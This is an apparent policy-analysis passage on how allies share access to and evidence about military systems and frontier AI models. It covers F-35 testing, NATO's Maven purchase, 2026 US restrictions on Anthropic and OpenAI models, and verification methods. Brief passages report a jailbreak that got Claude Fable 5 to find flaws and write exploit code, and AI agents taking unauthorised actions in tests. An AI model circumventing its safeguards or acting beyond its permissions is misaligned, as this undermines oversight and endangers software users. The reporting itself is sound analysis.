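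By May 2025 the F-35 programme had accepted 174 TR-3 jets that were not ready for combat, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). US forces used theirs for training. The programme withheld about $5 million per jet. Lockheed Martin could recover some of that money by meeting conditions such as showing that the weapons worked.

DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026, counted 158 TR-3 jets among the 812 F-35s delivered to US forces by the end of September 2025. None of the 158 was combat-capable. GAO's earlier total is higher, perhaps because it includes jets for foreign customers. DOT&E's count covers only US jets, so a partner's parliament cannot learn from it how many of its own country's new jets are ready to fight.

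One software release for the older jets also needed at least thirteen iterations, though developers had planned three. In February 2024 the operational test team, which British and Australian testers joined that fiscal year, stopped testing the release because of critical faults and instability. During fiscal 2025 the team filed 17 deficiency reports, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Test results from an earlier version can therefore be misleading even for functions the developer did not mean to change.

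Pilots sometimes have to restart the jet's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The logistics system cannot log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them. Some were never recorded, so partners would not have learned about them even under a duty to share incident reports.

The jets' readiness remained poor in 2026. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reported that in fiscal 2025, American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 44% of the time and all of them 25% of the time. Air Force officials partly blamed the new jets' software, along with corrosion and scarce parts. Lockheed Martin expected to begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026. The wider upgrade that depends on TR-3 will be complete in 2031 at the earliest, with fewer functions than planned.

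The programme office has objected that the testers highlight problems without giving repairs enough credit, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*. The Aviationist (2026), a military aviation news site, notes that the public report omits classified details and that F-35s have flown combat missions over Iran. Those missions show that many older jets work, but they do not show that the newer ones do.

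### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the alliance's technology agency, describes software that combines intelligence, helps with targeting and planning, and speeds up decisions. NATO bought the system six months after defining its needs, and expected its operational command to start using it within another 30 days.

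Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy Maven from Palantir without a competition. A representative of NATO's military headquarters said the system was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. Those countries' experience is useful evidence, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell how well it applies to NATO's own data and staff.

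NATO's announcement states that commanders can use AI "safely and securely", but gives no test results. It does not state who may use the data that passes through Maven, whether Palantir must report failures, or whether member states may inspect the software. The contract may cover all these points, since a press announcement would not normally list them. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* reports that NATO did not disclose the contract's value.

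In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst named Sylvia called the speed of the purchase "insane by defence standards". He said software typically takes years to buy and certify, and is usually out of date by then. A fast purchase avoids that problem but leaves members less time to run their own tests first.

NATO installed Maven at one headquarters after another, so some staff had experience of it before others. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He also urged care over the data going into and out of the system. In August 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway was teaching selected staff to use Maven so that it could bring the software into NATO exercises, according to the centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). Such exercises could produce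 evidence about Maven's failures, if NATO records the failures and shares them with its members.

### The AUKUS trials

AUKUS partners first put jointly developed AI on one another's autonomous systems for a surveillance mission in April 2023, at an airfield in England, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023).

Late that year they tested robotic ground vehicles in South Australia. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) describes a test of whether the vehicles could complete missions and stay connected under interference. The UK government said the aim was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors. The partners were therefore looking for faults together, rather than waiting for one of them to disclose its findings.

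At a later exercise in the United States, a joint AUKUS team retrained AI models and installed them on drones from all three countries. The UK government described a "seamless exchange of data and control". According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, in 2025 the partners ran AI on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time, using data from all three countries' sonar buoys to find submarines.

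A partner that helps retrain a model knows much more about it than one that receives a finished product, but little of that knowledge has reached the public. No detection rates, error counts or data-sharing terms from these trials are public, and an announcement that a demonstration succeeded does not provide that information.

| | F-35 test agreement | NATO's announcement on Maven | AUKUS AI trials |
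|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Joint tests and a US report, within disclosure rules | No results | Aims and activities described; no results found |
| **Data rights** | Detailed rules on sharing and use | Not mentioned | Data exchange described; no terms found |
| **Incident reports** | Safety notices "as soon as possible" | Not mentioned | No reporting rule found |
| **Partners' right to inspect** | Staff in the test team; extra tests with approval | Not mentioned | Joint work on the AI; no formal right found |

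### When withholding is justified

The developer of a shared system has good reasons to limit what its partners see, because every government that holds a secret can leak it and a partner's other relationships may change. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system that US officials feared could gather information about the jet. If Turkey had held the full source code, it would still have known the contents after its removal.

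Export law may also leave officials little choice. In a 2006 audit, the US Department of Defense's inspector general pressed the head of the F-35 programme to enforce the rules on disclosing information to foreigners at contractors' sites. An American engineer could not ignore those rules to help a British colleague.

Companies have commercial secrets too, and a government cannot pass on information it has no right to share. Before the government signs a contract, the 2014 agreement requires bidders to disclose any licence that would restrict sharing, and requires the contracting officer to try to obtain the rights that the partners need. NATO members could require the same when they buy AI. They will have less bargaining power once their headquarters depend on a product.

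These reasons better justify withholding source code and detailed lists of weaknesses than withholding all evidence of performance. To decide whether to keep its older network detector, B needs to know how often A's detector failed in testing, which version A tested, and on what kind of traffic, but it does not need the code.

Partners that want to modify a system have a stronger claim to the code, as Britain argued. But a partner that cannot get the code may still be able to negotiate the right to test updates and to keep using the old version until the new one passes.

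### How far the F-35 can inform AI

The F-35 programme is unusual because it has lasted more than two decades, its partners helped pay for its development, and its cost attracts constant scrutiny from Congress. NATO, by contrast, bought Maven as an existing product in six months. Allies that use commercial frontier models may have even less say over development, because the supplier can also change the model or withdraw access.

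Military forces could refuse to accept an F-35 and leave it parked at the factory. Users may be unable to refuse a remote software update unless their contract requires their consent. With AI, withholding payment until the supplier proves that a function works is easier than refusing delivery, provided that the buyer defines the test in advance.

The F-35's technical record is a better guide to AI than the program's politics. Its updates broke functions that had worked, and its users underreported failures. AI systems can have both problems and can also be more sensitive to local data. The F-35's multinational test team is therefore worth copying, but each partner should also test the AI system on its own data.

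Such testing could be much cheaper for AI than for aircraft. The F-35 testers need the programme to fund 12 specially equipped jets so that eight are available for most missions, and have struggled to get them. B could save a few thousand samples of its own network traffic, add simulated attacks, and test every new version of A's detector on them before installing it. B would need a working copy of the detector from A, but not the source code.

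## Which governments saw new AI models before release in 2026

Governments that wanted to try new frontier models in 2026 had no agreement like the one that put the F-35 partners' own staff in the test team. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, make the models with the strongest known hacking ability, and access depended on what those companies offered and what the US government allowed. Britain usually tested models before release, lost that access for some models in September, and appears to have regained it by November. Most other allies waited longer for access than Britain did.

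### April: a model too risky to sell

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. None of the named partners is a government, but Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

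In the US, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret networks, and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA soon tested Mythos for both defence and espionage, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). In one government test, the model found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours.

Britain had the best access of any ally. Its AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and companies submit their models voluntarily. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in April that the institute had tested Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* contrasts this with Germany, whose cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic and learned something about how the model worked but could not test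 it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with the company.

The British institute published its results, so governments without access could at least read them. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten in May. Ten attempts are too few for the difference between three and six to be strong evidence of improvement, but the newer version also completed the attack on a second network, which no earlier model had done. A government still relying on the April results in May would have underestimated the model.

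On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Most of them run critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the organisations or the countries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Letting a German electricity company scan its own code with Mythos, for example, would not give the German government a chance to evaluate the model.

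### Thirty days for Washington

Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on the same day. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models:

- The NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.
- Developers can give the US government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
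- Developers and the government work together to select the trusted partners that get early access.

Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, but the law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled its analysis, *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". By late June, OpenAI and Google were submitting models for government review and the White House was pressing Meta to do the same, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

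The 30 days end at the first release to other partners, which may come well before the public launch. American agencies therefore get access first, selected partners second and everyone else last. The order does not mention allied governments, so an ally would have to qualify as a trusted partner to get early access, and it guarantees no ally a minimum number of days.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and wants to launch it on 5 April. If US agencies use their full 30 days, until 31 March, an allied tester has five days before the launch. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May would have allowed 90 days. US agencies could then have had sole access until 30 May, leaving the ally no time to test unless the company postponed its launch. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

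### Two models withdrawn

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government and the British institute both tried to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

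Three days after the launch, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

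The order made no exception for close allies. It covered citizens of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*. Under its wording, British officials who had helped test Fable before the launch could no longer use the model.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

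Anthropic later tested weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could identify the same flaws. It also reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both claims, but they gain some support from a letter by security experts, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. The experts argued that other leading models had the same problem and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

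On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, the first to regain access. Albergotti and Smith (2026) note in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

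Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Washington still influenced who got Mythos 5. Most foreign users had to wait while Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" over which partners could have it.

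Anthropic also promised "designated government partners" more early access to future models and their safeguards, and notice of serious jailbreaks. The promises appear under a heading about the US government, with no equivalent for allies.

### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Just before the meeting, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for having no strong AI industry of its own. The Commerce Department could withdraw access again. EU institutions had openly demanded access. Stanciuc reports that only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been allowed to evaluate Mythos.

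The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls allied governments' responses mixed after Washington showed it could cut them off instantly. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, emphasised the opportunity, telling Politico that any capability available to adversaries was also available to allies if they moved first.

In the summit declaration, the allies promised to develop drones, AI models and other capabilities and to make them interoperable, so that their systems work together. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* warns that common standards built on American software would make Europe more dependent. Interoperability also makes early testing more important, because a fault in one country's model can affect the others. However, a pledge to make systems interoperable does not entitle an ally to examine them first.

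### Britain loses its place

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*). The Financial Times then reported that the British institute had not received the model for testing before release, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute until after its launch.

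Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision but said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

On 24 September Politico reported a broader restriction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next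 day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

The official's claim about past policy is compatible with Britain's earlier access, because US agencies may have tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra first and still left Britain time to test both before launch. In September, however, Britain's turn came too late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the White House request covered these launches. If American tests were still unfinished when a model went on sale, a request to wait for them kept Britain from testing it before release.

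The institute could presumably still test the public versions, but their safeguards can hide what the underlying models can do. In December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in tests with the safeguards off.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Reuters received no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the two companies (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which Reuters took as another sign of a shift in his position. Britain was also preparing to call for international regulation (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

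The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. This is the best evidence that access resumed, and it supports the Telegraph's report, but it does not show how many days the testers had.

| Model | Release | British institute's early access | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
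| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, selected organisations | Tested in April | British minister and the institute |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Tested before launch | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | About the start of September | Tested before launch | Cabinet Office |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations | None before release | Financial Times; the director acknowledged the lack of access |
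| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld | Press reports quoting officials |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Tested a pre-release version | The institute |

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had less access than Britain. It began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and three months after the model's release. It still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

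### Rules that few people have read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the review framework, and they finished it on 1 August. The White House did not publish it. During August it showed the framework to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller firms and those that release their models openly, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the text. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

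Classifying the NSA's test of hacking ability makes sense because the questions could show an attacker which methods the agency worries about most. The review procedure is much less sensitive, and developers need to know how long a review can last, what happens if they disagree with the result, and how officials choose trusted partners. The large companies at the August briefings may know the answers, but a small competitor would have to ask the government.

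Allied governments also cannot check whether September's request followed the framework or went beyond it unless they have read the text, and it is unclear whether any of them has. The Lawfare analysis calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's wording. The events of June and September support that description, since Anthropic and OpenAI both limited releases after hearing from the government. Publishing the framework would make it easier to tell when a government request is in effect mandatory.

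### What outside testers may publish

Allies can also learn from the reports that private testers publish. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the American non-profit METR would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

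OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

The power to redact may matter more at OpenAI, because a company can regard a great deal as confidential. An assessor that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a request for delay, even though a request sounds weaker than a right to impose one. If a report warns about a model that is due to launch, delaying the report until after the launch would remove most of its value to anyone deciding whether to use the model, even if nothing were redacted.

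METR works with both companies, so readers could see which one interferes more if METR marks what each company made it remove and states when it finished each report.

Under the June order, US agencies must keep companies' models confidential while they have them, and the NSA's test is classified. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The British institute has published detailed results on several models, which is one reason its exclusion affected people beyond its own staff.

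None of this gives an allied government the right to ask questions. Even a frank METR report may not cover the software that runs a particular country's hospitals.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it.

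Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses with the help of AI and told the US government about them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

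Telling the world at once would have been reckless if repairs were not ready. But allied governments need to know early which encryption methods are affected, because they depend on much the same ones as the United States, and replacing them across a country's networks can take years. The NSA is also an awkward first recipient because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could exploit a weakness that nobody else knows about. There is no evidence that it has misused these findings, but an ally would reasonably prefer not to depend on its restraint.

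The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argues for careful disclosure and against slowing the research. She thinks no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, keeping the details from allies protects them only until someone else finds the same weaknesses.

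In April, Anthropic published cryptographic commitments for many of the flaws Mythos Preview found, without waiting for repairs, and promised to reveal the details once the flaws were fixed. Outsiders can then confirm that Anthropic knew about a flaw by the date of its commitment. A commitment does not help an ally repair anything in the meantime, but it would make it harder for a company or government to lie about how long it had known about a flaw.

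### The case for going in stages

Staged access produced at least a long list of flaws to repair. By June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Anthropic also reported in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them, which strengthens the argument for giving defenders a head start.

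On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The Five Eyes agencies jointly warned in June that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

This forecast supports a short period of restricted access, but it also means that delay leaves an excluded ally less time to prepare. ENISA began its tests about three months after Anthropic made the forecast. By Anthropic's estimate, a quarter to a half of the time to prepare had already passed.

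The White House had a more specific reason for wanting access before Britain. Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems, and a foreign tester with the same model might find some of them too. State A has a similar reason for withholding its list of missed attacks until it has repaired its detector. The White House's reason justifies a delay for weaknesses found only in American systems, but it is less convincing for flaws in commercial software that British hospitals and ministries also use. Those flaws stay open to attack in Britain during the delay.

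Keeping Britain out may also have made the testing worse. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the handling of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. In August the institute had caught AI agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions during its tests, and such findings benefit American and British users equally.

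Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more exclusions. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign institutes that depend on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thinks it would be "unserious" for Britain to base its AI strategy on its own institute beyond the next two years. The October reversal weakens his prediction but doesn't refute it, since the administration could change its mind again.

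Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objects to this volatility and argues that regulators and officials need information about what the models can do. An ally can plan around a known 30-day wait but not around a sudden loss of access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also objects on democratic grounds, arguing that decisions about who may use these models are moving from open politics into national security, where few people can question them.

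Smaller developers have a separate complaint. The coalition that wrote to the White House argued that the secret framework helps the largest companies keep their lead. A small firm that unknowingly builds a covered model may learn the rules only when officials contact it. Firms that let anyone download their models most need to know the rules before a release, because they cannot withdraw a model afterward the way Anthropic withdrew Fable. These firms also had the least chance to read the rules.

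### Would a treaty have helped Britain?

Britain lost its early access without anyone breaking an agreement, because the companies had submitted models voluntarily and stopped when the White House asked them to. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Paris Call, which both companies signed in November, would not change this, because it commits them to outside testing only "where appropriate".

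A binding agreement could have required Washington to give Britain notice, a reason and an end date. The F-35 test agreement is a modest precedent. It requires a government that restricts certain information to tell its partners and discuss their objections. Even this would have been better than what happened in September, when the public learned of the request from a newspaper.

It is much less certain that an agreement would have kept the models available. In June the US government, citing national security, took only a few hours to override a company's arrangements with customers around the world. A treaty with a broad national-security exception would have allowed this. Britain also seems to have regained access within weeks without a treaty, although none of the reports establishes why Washington changed its position. Supporters of voluntary arrangements can fairly count this in their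 favour.

Private ownership of the models would be a further obstacle to a treaty. The US government could promise not to obstruct British testing, which would have covered September's request, but it could not guarantee access to a model that a company did not want to share unless Congress required companies by law to submit their models. The June order expressly avoids such a requirement. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all developers of frontier models, so the companies might not all resist.

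These disputes involved commercial models and friendly governments over about eight months, so they are poor evidence on whether rivals would honour a disclosure rule or whether an ally could see a model adapted for secret military work. The new US-China channel for AI incidents has no comparable public record yet.

Negotiators could use these dates to draft a clause that lets the developer's own government test a model first for up to 30 days and guarantees its partners at least 14 days of access before launch. The clause would have to define "launch" as the first release to anyone outside the company and its government testers. Otherwise it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to selected American organisations and did not put on general sale that September.

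## Technical tests of verification that protects secrets

A right to 14 days of early access would still leave open how much a partner's testers may see. Developers are more likely to accept a check that answers one agreed question and reveals little else, because the risk of exposing other secrets can make an agreement fail. Nuclear scientists have worked on such checks for warheads since the 1990s. In 2026 engineers tried comparable methods on AI models and chips, but much of what researchers propose for AI is still only a design.

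### A red light or a green light

An inspector who measures a warhead's radiation in detail may learn something about how to build one. An information barrier uses equipment and procedures to take the measurement, compare it with an agreed standard and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) call this the traditional approach to verifying warheads.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began developing a verification device together in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the design. A detector records gamma rays from a sealed container, and an electronic unit checks whether their energies match the declared material. The unit shows a green light if they match and a red light if they do not, then deletes the data. The two countries designed the device jointly because the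 result is useless to anyone who suspects that the device has been rigged.

Britain and Norway tested the information barrier in Norway in June 2009. Norway played an invented nuclear power that was dismantling a bomb, British experts played the foreign inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times over several days, and it confirmed the declared material each time. They also marked the seals on doors and containers with random patterns of glitter and compared photographs to see whether anyone had swapped a seal. The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had revealed no secrets.

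During the exercise, some seals peeled off painted walls, and inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, so some could take measurements unsupervised. A deeper problem was that the exercise had no way to show that the object had ever been a bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem" and had no solution to it.

A second exercise, at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, went worse. This time Norway played the inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and give information only on request. They supplied no building plans and would not discuss how the container was made. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the building and could not work out a suitable way to use the barrier there. Inspectors who see a barrier's result instead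 of the secret measurement still need enough background to interpret that result.

The two countries later built a version that checks whether plutonium is weapons-grade. They tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. In 2015 they still called it a research tool that would be challenging to use in the field.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

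An information barrier collects the secret before deleting it, so the host has to trust that the electronics do not leak it. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed a way to verify warheads without collecting the secret. A fuller version appeared in *Nature* in 2014. A zero-knowledge protocol convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

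The inspector starts with one warhead known to be genuine, sometimes called the "golden warhead", and checks whether the others match it:

1. In private, the host works out how many neutrons a detector would register behind a genuine warhead at each position.
2. The host preloads each detector with the difference between that number and an agreed total. If the total is 1,200 and the detector would register 700, the host preloads 500.
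3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors to use with which warhead, including the golden one.
4. The two sides fire neutrons through each warhead. Behind a genuine one, every detector ends up at about 1,200, whatever the warhead's design.

A flat result reveals nothing about the design. A fake produces bumps, so a host that cheats also risks giving away information.

The random choice stops the host from pairing a fake warhead with detectors prepared for that fake. Suppose that there are ten warheads, the golden one and nine fakes, and that the host has prepared nine sets of detectors for the fakes and one honest set. The pairing works only if the honest set happens to go to the golden warhead, which has a probability of 1 in 10. If the test would overlook a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's chance of escaping is at most

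1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 19%

Repeating the test with new random choices lowers it further.

In 2016 a Princeton team tested the physics on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. Neutrons left bubbles in seven gel-filled detectors, with an agreed total of about 1,190 bubbles in each. When the hidden arrangement of cubes matched the reference, the counts matched the agreed total to within the expected noise. The team then tried four fakes. It easily detected a mirror image, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube. The fourth fake, with one steel cube replaced by an aluminium one, was harder to detect because a genuine item would give a reading at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time. A longer count would better distinguish this fake from a genuine item.

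The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed unresolved questions, including how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead and how to use the technique safely on real weapons. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Alexander Glaser said in an article from Princeton University. The protocol does not remove this initialization problem.

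### Finding the chips and the buildings

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for AI: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe any one layer could verify compliance if states fully built it, but that cheaters will probably be able to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of development, but they add that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

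Most of these methods depend on knowing where the chips are. The concentrated supply chain helps with tracking new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the buildings for only 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

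Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden sites would be the first part to fail as dangerous projects come to need fewer chips.

Inspectors could start visiting known data centres now to count chips and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection "currently deployable", though inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspections and auditor-directed walkthroughs as relatively established, and audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers as novel. Inspecting a data centre confirms that the chips are there but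 does not show what they are computing.

### Rerunning samples of declared work

Inspectors could check what an operator's chips did by choosing parts of its logged work to be run again in a computing centre that both sides trust. With the same model and input, the rerun should produce the same output, but often it does not, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it was set to choose the most likely word each time.

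Engineers can remove the variation by keeping everything about the set-up the same. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every output matched exactly in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip and the same software. A different type of chip introduced tiny numerical differences, so the inspectors would need the same type of chip as the operator.

Karvonen and colleagues tolerate small differences instead. If the operator and the checker agree on the random numbers the model uses to choose each token (a word or part of a word), more than 98% of tokens match. From 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether an operator had substituted a heavily compressed copy of the model. It was less reliable at detecting a slight change in settings when honest operators used different types of chip. An ally could use such a test to check whether a supplier had secretly replaced the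 promised model with a cheaper one.

An operator could in principle prove mathematically that it had run a model correctly, without revealing the model. But such proofs still take too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

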